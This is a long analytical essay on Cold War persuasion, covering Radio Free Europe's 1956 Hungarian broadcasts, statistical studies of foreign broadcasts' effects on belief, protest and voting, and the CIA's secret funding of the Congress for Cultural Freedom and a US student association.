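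Historians disagree more seriously about Nagy. Radio Free Europe's commentators attacked him, often viciously, although their written guidance was to wait and see. Like most Western observers, they believed he had called in the Soviet troops, and he did not make clear until 30 October that he had not. The political scientist Charles Gati thinks the station should have backed Nagy in the second week of the revolt. Johnson thinks the attacks were indefensible but that support would hardly have saved Nagy, because power had already passed to the people in the streets. Neither can test what Moscow would have accepted from a stronger Nagy.

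#### Why Hungarians expected help

The station commissioned a survey of 1,000 Hungarian refugees in Austria. By Johnson's account, half felt that American stations had made Washington seem ready to go to war for Hungary. A shorter Hoover Institution article puts the share at nearly 40% and refers to Western broadcasts in general. Both figures are large, but people who fled after a defeat may have remembered the broadcasts differently from those who stayed.

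Some of the blame may belong to other stations. Radio Madrid and a Russian émigré station in Germany did promise armed volunteers, and listeners could not always tell which station they were hearing. The end of jamming may also have raised hopes. The head of Hungary's jamming operation ordered his technicians to shut down on 24 October, and the historian István Rév argued at the conference that the suddenly clear signal could itself have convinced people that help was coming.

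Johnson puts more weight on accurate journalism. Radio Free Europe reported real demonstrations in New York, speeches by politicians, and shipments of food and blood, and Hungarians concluded that the West cared too much to let them lose. He argues that the station could not have corrected this belief on its own, because only Western leaders could rule out military action.

Two of his own examples suggest otherwise. A BBC commentary told Hungarians plainly that Britain could not intervene because "that would mean World War". On 9 November, Radio Free Europe's Polish service told its listeners that the United States was too far away to protect Poland effectively from a Soviet attack. The Hungarian service could have given a similar warning without announcing American policy.

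#### The rules that followed

Only one of the American managers who checked scripts after broadcast spoke Hungarian, and the Hungarian service's director was ill during the crisis. The CIA's *Rethinking the Role of Free Europe Committee and Radio Free Europe* (1956) reports that New York headquarters did not object to the attacks on Nagy until 2 November and never forwarded some of the agency's guidance to Munich. Radio Liberty showed that tighter control was possible. Its president restricted it to news about Hungary, and its staff complied although they resented the order.

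In early 1957 Radio Free Europe replaced the Hungarian director and dismissed his deputy and twelve others, including Thury. Johnson describes the lessons that guided later programmes, some of which took years to settle:

| What happened in 1956 | Later practice |
|---|---|
| Programmes gave military advice | Give listeners information, never tactical advice |
| Commentators attacked Nagy | Do not take sides between local leaders |
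| Editors turned rebel demands into manifestos of their own | Report local demands without adding a platform |
| Programmes relayed calls to resist with approval | Do not relay local calls for violence |
| Managers found bad scripts too late | Review more programmes afterwards and discuss key ones beforehand in a crisis |

Managers rejected the more drastic idea of approving every script in advance because they thought it would be impractical and would ruin the broadcasts. Radio Free Europe kept to the new practice when Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, leaving out occasional Czechoslovak calls for violent resistance, even those that Western newspapers printed. Johnson considers this justified, even though it withheld true and relevant news from listeners.

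### Testimony from both sides

Dissidents at the Stanford conference praised the stations. Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who became president, called RFE/RL's influence "great and profound" in a video message. The human rights campaigner Elena Bonner recalled that during the failed Soviet coup of August 1991 Radio Liberty was "literally, on the barricades with us". Oleg Kalugin, a former head of Soviet foreign counterintelligence, thought Mikhail Gorbachev might not have resisted the plotters if he had not been listening to Radio Liberty.

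Some former Eastern bloc officials agreed that Western broadcasts had influence. Markus Wolf, East Germany's spymaster, wrote in his memoirs that Radio Free Europe was the most effective means of influencing people against the East. János Berecz, once Hungary's propaganda chief, made the more modest claim at the conference that young people had accepted Western broadcasts as a source of information.

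These witnesses had their own reasons to remember radio as important. The stations had given dissidents a voice that their governments denied them. Former officials may have found it more comfortable to blame their defeat on foreign broadcasts than on their own failures. The conference also relied heavily on former station staff, and people who had listened for years without changing their minds had little reason to attend.

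Several participants were sceptical. Tůma found that foreign radio never started a crisis in Czechoslovakia or decisively influenced the government's policies, though it did encourage the opposition. The historian Jordan Baev thought it "unrealistic" to discuss the effect of Radio Free Europe in Bulgaria without objective data. The political scientist Ken Jowitt considered corruption within the regimes and Gorbachev's reforms decisive in ending communism. He also suggested that private listening may have helped those regimes, because it let people feel they were resisting without risking public protest.

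Parta calls Western radio "indispensable" to the transformation of the Soviet Union but insists that the real change came from within. He also leaves open the possibility that radio mainly sustained existing critics, though the archives contain some evidence that it could do more. In the 1950s, Radio Free Europe broadcast the revelations of Józef Światło, a defector from Poland's secret police, which almost immediately caused serious tension within the police and the party. One conference participant described how RIAS broadcasts from Berlin had disillusioned Wolfgang Leonhard, a Moscow-trained communist who later defected to Yugoslavia.

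Sustaining critics could also matter a great deal if they later gained influence. Kalugin thought Radio Liberty had done little to sway ordinary Soviet citizens, whom he called too fearful to tune in. That is hard to reconcile with an audience of tens of millions. He believed the station mainly influenced the political elite, who read the KGB's transcripts of its broadcasts for years and came to see that the country needed to change. Testing this would require records of what those officials read and how they argued for reform. Johnson and Parta, in *Cold War Broadcasting*, expect that thousands of relevant documents remain in the archives, especially in Russia.

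## What statistical studies show about effects on belief and behaviour

A small number of economists and political scientists have studied the effects of Cold War foreign broadcasts through natural experiments, using accidents of geography and physics that left some places without a signal. They use this method because audience surveys and archives cannot show what people would have thought or done if they had never heard a foreign station. Experimenters who study language models can measure effects directly by assigning people to messages at random.

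### Gaps in reception

In the 1980s West German television reached most of East Germany, but distance and hills kept the signal from most of the Dresden district in the south-east and parts of the north-east. East Germans moved across a county border only about once in a lifetime, so few can have moved into or out of the Dresden district because of television reception. If the district otherwise resembled the rest of the country, a difference in political attitudes should come from what people could watch.

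*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this accident to estimate how watching affected political attitudes. It compared districts that had a signal with the district that mostly did not, because viewers and non-viewers may have differed politically before they started watching. It then divided the difference in attitudes by the difference in the share of people who watched. For example, if average support for the government is 0.1 points higher where there is a signal, and the signal raises the share of viewers by 50 percentage points, then watching must have raised support by 0.2 points among people who watched only because they had a signal.

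The calculation depends on four assumptions. The first is that attitudes would have been the same in both areas without the television, at least after adjusting for known differences such as age and parents' occupations. The second is that living within range affects attitudes only through watching. The third is that the signal makes people more likely to watch, and the fourth is that nobody watches only when out of range. The last two are hardly in doubt for East Germany, but researchers cannot test the first two directly, and the threats to them vary with the technology. Gehlbach, in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, points out that a study using longwave radio has to consider local geology, which affects how far the signal travels. Geology can also affect what people farm or mine, and so perhaps their politics.

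Even if all four assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to compliers, the people who would watch West German television if they had a signal and would not if they lacked one. They make up 62% of the population, the difference between the 64% of respondents in the Dresden district who never watched and the 2% elsewhere. Roughly a third of people in the district watched anyway, presumably with better antennas or on trips. They were probably among the keenest viewers, but because they would have watched anywhere, the comparison cannot show how television affected them. A similar study of Radio Liberty would miss the dissidents who sat up at night to hear it through the jamming.

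### West German television and support for the regime

Kern and Hainmueller used a survey that East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research conducted between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. It covered 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults. To convince them that their answers were anonymous, the institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups, such as lecture classes, and collected them in a sealed urn. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 4:

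| Statement | Viewers compared with non-viewers | Estimated effect of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| Closely attached to East Germany | −0.01 | +0.26 |
| Political power is exercised in line with my views | −0.01 | +0.19 |

The direct comparison shows almost no difference between viewers and non-viewers, but the estimate based on the signal shows that watching made people more supportive of the communist regime. Both results make sense if young people who were already critical of the regime were more likely to watch, which would have hidden the effect in the direct comparison.

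The effect is moderate, about a fifth to a quarter of a step on the scale. Kern and Hainmueller describe it as an increase of 11% to 15%, but they appear to count the lowest answer as zero. Relative to the raw averages, the increase is 7% to 9%.

Their explanation is escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and West German television gave people something to do in the evening. Watching it raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Another possible explanation is that reports of crime and unemployment put East Germans off the West. Watching lowered attachment to West Germany by about 0.17 points, but that result was not statistically significant.

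The obvious weakness is that nearly all the findings depend on one district, Dresden. If young people there were less loyal for some other reason, Kern and Hainmueller would have wrongly attributed the greater loyalty elsewhere to television. They checked 24 social and economic measures, from housing space to the crime rate, and found nothing unusual about Dresden. The district had also not voted unusually in 1946, in the last reasonably free elections before television arrived. A 1984 survey gave similar results, including when they replaced the Dresden respondents with 167 from Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had little reception. This makes it less likely that something peculiar to Dresden explains the findings.

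Applications to leave the country follow the same pattern. People could lose their jobs for applying for an exit visa, so applications are a more demanding measure of discontent than a questionnaire. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without West German television averaged 6.0 new applications a year per thousand residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. However, the comparison covers only 16 counties, and East Berlin, where reception was good, had the second-highest application rate of the eight districts in 1988.

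The regime seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In the early 1960s, communist youth squads tore down antennas that pointed west. In the late 1980s, the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, and local party officials and the mayor pleaded with the state to let it stay. They reported that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials and mayor had an obvious reason to say so, but in August 1988 the Politburo, the party's top committee, legalised almost all private use of satellite dishes.

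The two West German channels were public broadcasters, not a state persuasion campaign. They made programmes mainly for West Germans, with plenty of entertainment, so the result may not apply to a station such as Radio Free Europe that concentrated on the failings of the local regime. The result also covers only young people. But it is strong evidence against the common assumption that access to Western media was enough to turn people against communism, and it gives more weight to the Soviet survey in which most listeners named music and entertainment as a motive.

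### Did foreign broadcasts spread protest?

Broadcasts could have encouraged protest without changing anyone's opinion of the regime, by showing people who already wanted to protest that enough others would turn out to make it worth the risk. East German media first ignored the demonstrations of autumn 1989 and then blamed them on a few antisocial thugs, while West German television showed them on the evening news. If that information was decisive, protest should have spread faster where people could receive West German television.

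Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, used survey data and county records to test whether West German television affected the spread of protest in East Germany. He matched counties without West German television to otherwise similar counties that had it, and compared how protest spread. The difference was not statistically significant. In *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), a commentary on the study in The Monkey Cage, a political scientist wrote that the matched counties might have differed in some other way, but could not think of a likely one.

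Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern returned to the question with more detailed data, and summarised their results in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They calculated signal strength across the country from the terrain and the technical details of each transmitter, then compared it with 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990, mostly from police and secret police records. Using those records avoided the bias of news reports, which would show more protests wherever journalists were paying attention. After adjusting for more than 20 differences between counties, they again found no sign that television made protest more likely. The result held when they looked only at each county's first protest, and when they allowed for a stronger effect before the Wall fell, when information was scarcer.

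The uprising of June 1953 is a better test of a state persuasion campaign, because RIAS, the American station in Berlin, deliberately broadcast to East Germans. Historians have generally given it much of the credit for how fast the revolt spread. The book chapter *Rias Berlin and the June 17, 1953, Uprising in East Germany* calls the station's role "decisive", and observers on both sides of the Iron Curtain thought so at the time. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff (2018), in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared protests in individual municipalities with the strength of the RIAS signal there. They found no evidence that the station caused the protests to spread, and concluded that social ties probably played an important part.

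This result weakens the usual account, in which RIAS sped up the demonstrations by reporting the strikes in Berlin, but does not refute it. One person with a good radio could have told a whole factory, and workers from that factory could have told the next town. The news would then have reached places with poor reception almost as quickly as places with good reception, and the statistical comparison would have shown no effect even if the broadcasts had sped up the demonstrations.

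More independent tests would help, because Kern is an author of all four of these East German studies. Three of them found no effect on protest, but finding no evidence of an effect is less informative than a precise estimate close to zero, because there may still be a modest effect.

Paula's *Repression Will Be Televised* reached a different conclusion about 1989 by studying what West German television reported instead of who could receive it. Paula combined daily records of protest and repression in each municipality with an analysis of the broadcasts. When West German television reported repression in one place, protests became more likely across the country but less likely in the surrounding communities. Repression that the broadcasts did not cover had no effect on the spread of protest. The covered incidents may have been more dramatic, so television coverage may not explain the whole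 difference. But a study that only compares places with and without reception could easily miss this pattern, since the national increase and the local decrease both depend on where the repression happened.

### Radio Liberty and the Russian election of 1991

Radio Liberty reached most of its audience by shortwave, so differences in reception caused by hills are of little use for studying its effects. But shortwave signals reflect off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere where conditions vary by place and time. A broadcast can therefore come through clearly in one district and poorly in another for reasons unrelated to local politics.

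Garcia-Arenas, an economist, used NASA measurements of the ionosphere to estimate how well each Russian electoral district could receive Radio Liberty, and compared these estimates with the results of the 1991 presidential election, the country's first democratic election. Better reception significantly increased support for Boris Yeltsin and reduced support for the communists. Survey evidence and a series of placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, supported the result. The placebo tests are important because ionospheric conditions and political loyalties both tend to change gradually from place to place, so the two could line up by chance.

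This study comes closest of all the signal-based studies to testing what Radio Liberty's supporters claimed for it, and it found an effect in the direction they expected. Yeltsin was grateful to the station and invited it to open a Moscow bureau after the failed coup of August 1991, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yeltsin Welcomes Radio Liberty's Presence in Russia*. But the Soviet Union had stopped jamming the station in 1988, and voters now had a real choice between candidates. Neither was true for most of the Cold War, so the result cannot be applied to the 1960s or 1970s.

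It may also be consistent with the East German results. Voting for Yeltsin by secret ballot was much less risky than marching in Leipzig, so a broadcast may change people's votes without getting them to protest.

### Serbian radio and the persuasion rate

These studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. A 2-point change in the vote is impressive if one person in twenty heard the message and much less so if everyone did. Economists therefore often calculate a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their behaviour because of a message, out of those who heard it and would not have acted that way already:

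f = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × [1 / (1 − y0)]

Here f is the persuasion rate. The terms yT and yC are the shares of people who take the action, such as voting for a certain party, in places with and without the signal. The terms eT and eC are the shares who hear the message in those same places, and y0 is the share who would take the action if nobody heard the message.

In an invented example, a foreign station supports an opposition party:

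| | Towns with a good signal | Towns with a poor signal |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to the station | eT = 75% | eC = 25% |
| Vote for the party | yT = 26% | yC = 22% |

The vote differs by 4 percentage points and listening by 50, so listening raises support by 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. In the towns with a poor signal, a quarter of people still listen, which adds 2 points to the party's vote. Without the station, the party would have 20% of the vote (y0 = 0.2). That leaves 80% of people for the station to win over, so the persuasion rate is 0.08 ÷ 0.8, or 10%. Leaving out the last step would understate the station's success, because it would count people who already supported the party as people the station had failed to persuade.

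*Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to Croatia after the Cold War. Serbia and Croatia had fought a war between 1991 and 1995. Serbian public radio, which still had a nationalist slant, was meant for listeners in Serbia, but its signal also reached some Croatian villages near the border. Croats can easily understand Serbian, and many tuned in, partly for the music.

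The researchers drove to 139 villages with a portable radio and found Serbian public stations in 16 of them. In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties' vote share was 2.3 percentage points higher in those villages, against an average of about 7%. Moderate nationalists lost votes, while the Social Democrats gained in some versions of the analysis, which suggests that the broadcasts polarised voters. Graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" was also much more common where Serbian radio was available. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the villages with good reception were more nationalistic for some other reason.

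In an experiment that supported the result, 80 Croatian students each listened to about 15 minutes of news and songs. Those who heard material from Serbian public radio then expressed much colder feelings towards Serbs than those who heard only Croatian radio, but not towards Bosnians or Hungarians. A more neutral Serbian station had a smaller effect on answers to several questions. The experiment matched the election results less well, because it increased support for moderate nationalists and had no significant effect on support for extreme ones.

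The estimated persuasion rate is 4.3%. Only 56% of eligible people voted, so the 2.3-point gain equals about 1.3% of everyone eligible. Listening was 31 percentage points higher in villages with a signal, and about 94% of people would not otherwise have supported the extreme parties. A second calculation based on signal strength gives 2.7%. DellaVigna and colleagues place these figures at the low end of published estimates of how media affect their intended audiences. The figures are also less precise than they look, because the 31-point difference comes from street interviews with only 70 people in nine villages. If the true difference in listening were half as large, the persuasion rate would double.

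The broadcasts made Croats more hostile to the country that produced them, so "persuasion" is an odd word for their effect. A sponsor who counted only listeners would have considered the broadcasts a success.

### American and Soviet interventions in elections

Researchers can also measure foreign influence through elections, without relying on gaps in reception. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), the political scientist Dov Levin examined 938 competitive national elections in 148 countries between 1946 and 2000. He found 117 cases in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately tried to help or hurt one side. They intervened in about one election in nine, using methods that included campaign money, forged documents, public promises of aid and public threats to withdraw it.

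Levin then estimated how each election would have gone without the intervention, using the previous result, economic growth, the number of parties and other factors. Complete data existed for 698 elections. On average, an intervention raised the vote share of the side it supported by 3.2 percentage points, which is a lot in a close race. The uncertainty range was about 0.8 to 5.6 points. In the same data, an incumbent needed about eight extra percentage points of economic growth to gain as much.

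American interventions had an estimated effect of 3.1 points, and Soviet or Russian interventions had an estimated effect of 3.3 points. But the Soviet and Russian estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 9.

#### Open and secret interventions

Levin counted an intervention as secret if the average voter did not know about any of the important acts or did not know that they were meant to affect the election. By this definition, 42 of the 117 interventions were open, and ten of those also had a secret part. Levin (2017), summarising the results, reported that open interventions helped the preferred side significantly more than secret ones.

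An open intervention can do more than a secret one, which may explain this result even though voters might be expected to punish a candidate whom a foreign power openly supports. A government can publicly promise or threaten a whole electorate, whereas secret help has to stay small enough to hide. Comparing open and secret interventions therefore partly means comparing large interventions with small ones, and economic pressure with campaign support. It does not isolate the effect of telling people who is behind a message.

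Levin's own theory also points to a selection problem. Great powers do not usually waste money on hopeless candidates, and candidates who expect to win have little reason to accept help that might later embarrass them. In Venezuela in 1958, the United States stayed out partly because the candidate it approached was confident of winning without its help. Interventions therefore cluster in close elections, and their average effect may not apply to other elections.

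Governments also choose between open and secret intervention according to how voters are likely to react, which they learn from local allies. In West Germany in 1953, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pressed the Americans for open support. In Thailand in 1969, the side the United States was helping insisted on secrecy, and an American document warned that "a leak would destroy them". If governments act openly where voters welcome their support and secretly where voters would resent it, open interventions will do better even if openness itself has no effect.

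The list of secret cases is also probably incomplete, because an operation that left no trace cannot appear in the data. If the best-run operations were also the best hidden, the figures understate how effective secrecy was. Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, searched for missed cases and extended the data to 2014, which increased the number of interventions by 37.4%. He repeated one of the main tests and found no sign that the effects had changed after the Cold War.

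A review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that it is extremely difficult to separate the effects of foreign interventions from everything else that affects a vote, and that Levin's attempts face this problem too. A country's founding elections are a major exception to the average. According to *Meddling in the ballot box*, Levin's later book, interventions in these elections usually harm the side they are meant to help. A gain in votes also doesn't necessarily mean that voters like the foreign power more. In a field experiment in Lebanon by Daniel Corstange and Nikolay Marinov, which Levin cites, open support for one side improved the foreign power's image among that side's voters and damaged it among their opponents.

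### Why the statistics clash with testimony

Dissidents, former officials and station staff often describe foreign broadcasts as indispensable, while most studies that compare East German areas by their reception of those broadcasts found no effect on protest. One reason for the disagreement is that these studies can detect only differences between places. Suppose that foreign television raises the share of people willing to protest from 10% to 15% in counties that receive it, and that viewers then tell friends and relatives elsewhere until the share reaches 15% there too. The broadcasts have increased willingness to protest by half across the country, but a comparison of counties would show no effect.

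The same is true of any effect that worked through the national leadership. Better state television news, or a decision that party leaders changed after reading Radio Free Europe transcripts, affected towns with good and bad reception alike.

The protest studies also cover short periods, days in 1953 and a few months in 1989 and 1990. They can test whether broadcasts helped people to act at the time, but not whether decades of foreign news had gradually made the regime less believable everywhere. The study of East German attitudes is less open to this objection, because many of its respondents had grown up with West German television. Even after years of access, the young people who could watch it supported the regime more than they would have without it.

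A witness who saw a demonstration on West German television and joined one the next week can accurately report both events, but cannot know whether a friend's phone call would have had the same result. Histories of the revolution seldom include people who watched the same news and stayed at home. The statistical studies do include them, so they are better evidence on whether having a signal at home made people more likely to protest. Anyone who credits Western broadcasts with the revolution of 1989 now needs to show that the broadcasts worked in some other way, such as by word of mouth or through their influence on the leadership.

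## What declassified files show about secret funding of culture

Unlike broadcasts, secret subsidies for magazines and student groups left no gaps in reception for economists to study, so most of the evidence about them comes from the sponsors' own records. The fullest account is *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), an internal CIA history based on the agency's files and on interviews with about three dozen retired managers, case officers and agents.

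A government panel declassified most of the text in June 2023, and the CIA released its own copy in 2025. Both copies have blanks, though not always in the same places. For example, the chapter on managing the money, *Trial and Error*, opens with Allen Dulles, who later ran the agency, taking an interest in its "labor operations", but the word "labor" is missing from the 2025 copy.

### How an operation worked

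The covert action office that the CIA set up in 1948 had few contacts abroad, so it looked for private Americans who had them. It preferred to work with liberals and socialists. Its officers agreed with the Italian socialist writer Ignazio Silone, who argued at the Berlin conference of 1950 that the West could best weaken communism's appeal by offering social reform of its own.

The office's partners already believed that communism was dangerous. In March 1949, Sidney Hook and other New York intellectuals had upstaged a Soviet-backed peace conference at the Waldorf-Astoria, with money partly from a union leader and Hook's own savings. As soon as the conference closed, the CIA began planning its own response to the next one.

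#### Making the approach

In 1950 the US National Student Association wanted to send delegates to a student congress in Prague but could not afford the fares. A friend from Harvard and two other men drove Fred Houghteling, the association's executive secretary, to an isolated spot outside Madison, Wisconsin. They told him "the government" would pay and disguise the money as a gift from two wealthy philanthropists. The sum was reportedly $10,000 to $12,000. A few weeks later Houghteling went to Chicago with a colleague who knew nothing about the arrangement and formally asked the two donors for the money.

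#### Passing the money

In the early operations, a CIA case officer sometimes handed over the money and said it came from an anonymous donor. The sums soon became too large for that story to be believable, so the agency created dummy foundations. It also used real foundations as go-betweens, which allowed the groups it funded to name a genuine donor.

Reporters later worked out how some of the money moved. In 1964 a dummy foundation called the Price Fund gave $6,000 to the Rabb Foundation, a family charity, which that same year gave the student association $6,000 to pay off a debt. The Rabb Foundation also received $15,000 from another of the CIA's channels and soon passed the same amount to the Farfield Foundation, the official patron of the Congress for Cultural Freedom. Because the amounts matched, anyone who saw both payments could guess that the Rabb Foundation was passing the money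 on.

From 1957, American tax authorities required charitable foundations to file a confidential list of the gifts they received and a public list of the grants they made. Accountants often attached both lists to the public part of the form, and clerks filed them where anyone could read them. This made it easier to see both where a foundation's money came from and where it went.

By then the CIA's funding system was too big to repair easily. A Senate committee later examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 American foundations made between 1963 and 1966, excluding the three largest, Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. At least 108 of the grants involved CIA money, including nearly half of those for international activities.

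Warner thinks the design had a basic flaw, because a client needed a donor it could plausibly name, and a donor that could survive questions had to keep records. In August 1964 Wright Patman, a congressman investigating foundations, publicly identified eight of the CIA's channels after the agency failed to send him further details it had promised. The agency stopped using those eight but could not remove their names from files all over the country. In October 1966 an internal study warned that a full exposure could come "next week, or next month".

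#### Deciding who should know

Only a few people in each client group knew about the CIA's involvement. Warner calls them "brokers" because they kept both the agency and the group committed to the arrangement. The Congress for Cultural Freedom's first permanent executive committee had seven members, and apparently only one of them, the American trade unionist Irving Brown, knew about the CIA's role.

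Participants who did not know about the secret funding were valuable partly because their support was sincere. In 1957 the Congress for Cultural Freedom helped to send John Steinbeck, Ralph Ellison and other American writers to an international conference in Tokyo, less than a year after Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian revolt. The Japanese press covered the conference heavily, and a local journalist said it was worth ten years of work by the US government's information service. The Congress claimed to have made Japanese intellectuals less neutral in the Cold War, but the journalist's praise is weak evidence for that.

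Many people were somewhere between witting and unwitting. Rumours of secret American money had circulated since 1950, and many participants heard them but did not ask further. The historian Walter Laqueur, who co-edited one of the Congress's journals, recalled that he had not known, "nor did I try very hard to find out". Others found the idea of a spy agency paying for literary magazines far-fetched, according to Persuasion's *The Long War of Ideas*.

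The official story was also believable. Irving Kristol, the first American co-editor of the Congress's magazine *Encounter*, had met the Farfield Foundation's trustees at a party and could see that they were very rich. *Encounter* lost about $40,000 a year, which the trustees could easily have covered themselves.

#### Allowing criticism

CIA managers saw an advantage in letting the groups they funded criticise American policy. An internal history of Allen Dulles's years as director called the display of unorthodox views "a potent weapon against monolithic Communist uniformity". In 1953 the Congress for Cultural Freedom asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom a court had sentenced to death for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. It later protested to the governor of Alabama about segregation. Michael Josselson, who ran the Congress for the CIA, thought such statements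 did no harm and gave the organisation a reputation for integrity among the people it wanted to reach.

A magazine's criticism of Washington is poor evidence that Washington did not fund the magazine, because even sincere criticism could help the sponsor.

### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

The idea for the Berlin conference came partly from Ruth Fischer, a former leader of the German Communist Party. In August 1949 she met two other anti-communists in Frankfurt, the American journalist Melvin Lasky and the Austrian writer Franz Borkenau, and then drafted a proposal. She imagined a rally of former communists "giving the Politburo hell right at the gate of their own hell". Some CIA officers were unimpressed, and the plan made no progress for months.

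Josselson revived the plan for the conference in January 1950 as a cultural event. Born in Estonia, he had worked as a buyer for American department stores and interrogated prisoners for the US Army. In occupied Berlin he had hired a newspaper's staff and set its political line in less than two weeks, in time to influence the city's first postwar election. On 7 April 1950 Frank Wisner, the head of the covert action office, approved $50,000 for the conference.

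The conference's steering committee founded a permanent organisation that November. It moved to Paris, where Josselson, as administrative secretary, decided much of what it did. In 1952 it staged a festival of modern art and music, including works by Prokofiev and Shostakovich that Stalin had banned. One critic called the festival "an extremely popular fiasco".

The magazines lasted longer. *Encounter* began publishing in London in October 1953, at first mainly for Asian readers, and quickly became one of the leading cultural reviews in English. Josselson called it "our greatest asset", according to The Nation's *When the CIA Was the NEA*. Other magazines included *Preuves* in French, *Cuadernos* in Spanish and *Das Forum* in German. By 1960 the Congress had committees in 19 countries, six major journals and ten officially associated ones.

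The Congress for Cultural Freedom was the most expensive of the three operations that Warner studied, but its total cost is still secret. The released text breaks off where the figure seems to be given. The CIA division that took over the Congress in 1952 had a budget of more than $28 million for the following year. Most of this went to the committees behind Radio Free Europe and a similar programme for Asia. The division set aside just over $2.3 million for all its cultural, labour and voluntary projects, so the Congress must have received less than that from this part of the budget.

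#### What the CIA insisted on

Wisner first ordered Josselson to keep Lasky, the Berlin conference's general secretary, out of sight. Lasky worked for the American occupation government, and his prominence made people suspect that Washington was behind the event. Josselson refused, arguing that Lasky's name had attracted many of the participants. After the conference, Wisner threatened to withhold support from the new organisation unless Lasky left. Lasky had to go, but eight years later he became co-editor of *Encounter*.

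The CIA also stopped funding the Congress's own American branch. In 1952 the branch's members fell out in public over Senator Joseph McCarthy, whose hunt for communists in American institutions was at its height. Wisner feared the quarrel would draw McCarthy's attention to the Congress, so he telephoned a contact in the branch, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, and asked him to calm the dispute. Hook, whom the CIA briefed on its role that year, agreed the branch should avoid controversy. The branch continued to discuss McCarthy anyway, and in 1954 it helped publish a book against him. CIA managers decided the branch had become too controversial and ended its subsidy in 1955. It suspended its activities in January 1957.

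The agency had allowed the Paris office to defend the Rosenbergs but would not let the New York branch argue about McCarthy. The decision was not purely political, because by then the branch was also irritating Josselson and losing members over its feuds. But risk to the sponsor seems to have mattered more than whether a statement was anti-American.

### The student association

In early 1951 a CIA officer advised against offering the National Student Association a subsidy, because the association had never knowingly taken government money and feared for its independence. Around the same time, one of the association's leaders was planning to ask the State Department to help find donors. Another leader complained in 1952 that promising work in Latin America might collapse "for the lack of a few thousand dollars". The CIA's secret relationship with the association became permanent that year.

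CIA money paid for representatives in Europe and Asia, exchange trips and a summer seminar for promising students. The subsidy was small by the agency's standards but made up most of the association's budget. The funding raised awkward questions because the foundations paid generously for foreign travel but would not pay for anything at home.

The CIA wanted the association to break with the International Union of Students, a Soviet-controlled body based in Prague. The trip the agency arranged through Houghteling helped a good deal. In Prague, students carried the Korean delegates through the hall during a demonstration in support of North Korea, which an American delegate timed at twenty and a half minutes. The Americans came home convinced that they could no longer work with the union. The CIA had influenced their views by paying for them to see the union firsthand, without giving them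 any message. The association still refused to commit to a rival organisation because it feared splitting the world's students into two camps.

According to Warner, the agency seldom intervened in the association's political debates. The association supported desegregation, and several Southern colleges left in protest. While receiving CIA money, the association also criticised the escalation of the war in Vietnam in 1965 and called for American troops to withdraw in 1966.

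The agency's money still gave it power over the association. When the agency reduced the subsidy in 1966, the association's president, Philip Sherburne, had to warn his board that staff might lose their jobs. He had already decided to end the relationship, but he needed time to find other donors.

### Books and briefing papers

The CIA also secretly paid to send Western books to Eastern Europe. From 1956 the organisation behind Radio Free Europe posted them to individuals and libraries, often through ordinary publishers so that the parcels looked commercial. It also gave books to East Europeans visiting the West, who carried them home. George Minden, a Romanian exile who directed the programme for many years, favoured literature, art and philosophy over political tracts. The historian Alfred Reisch put the total at about ten million books and magazines by 1991.

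Many recipients wrote to thank the senders or ask for more. Their letters prove that some parcels got past the censors and found eager readers, but they are little evidence of how people who never wrote responded or what the books changed. The Congress's magazines also crossed the border. Laqueur thought they were particularly influential in Poland, though he had edited one of them.

Britain's Information Research Department did not need a front organisation for its main work. It gave papers to journalists and politicians, who could publish the material under their own names if they agreed not to name the source. Even if the facts were correct, readers could not tell that a government had selected them. The department also helped to distribute George Orwell's *Animal Farm* abroad in translation and as a comic strip. Its money came from the budget of the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's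 foreign spy agency, and Warner notes that the department soon also began to assist "subversive operations".

### What Moscow spent, and how it kept control

American officials justified their subsidies by pointing to Soviet spending, but their figures for it varied enormously:

| Estimate | What it covered | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported view of American intelligence agencies, about 1951 | All propaganda by the Soviet Union and its allies, at home and abroad | $1.5 billion |
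| CIA division responsible for the Congress, 1952 | Soviet cultural propaganda | Perhaps $200 million |
| US Congress, 1980 | Two Soviet fronts, the International Union of Students and the World Federation of Democratic Youth | About $2.5 million |

These figures cover different things, so they may not contradict each other. But Warner says the CIA division offered no evidence for its $200 million figure. He considers the 1980 figure the lowest estimate for the two youth fronts and perhaps the most accurate, although Moscow may have lost interest in students by then. If the 1980 figure is also roughly right for the 1950s, the CIA was not as hopelessly outspent in this field as its officers had feared.

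Students from 38 countries founded the International Union of Students in 1946, and East European communists and Soviet agents soon dominated its permanent staff. One of its first vice presidents, Alexander Shelepin, later headed the KGB. The leadership suppressed objections and passed one-sided resolutions, which drove many Western members away. After 1955 the union became more flexible and called for cooperation with other student unions. Student groups backed by the CIA then found it much harder to compete, especially among students from Asia, Africa and Latin America who cared more about colonialism than about Stalin.

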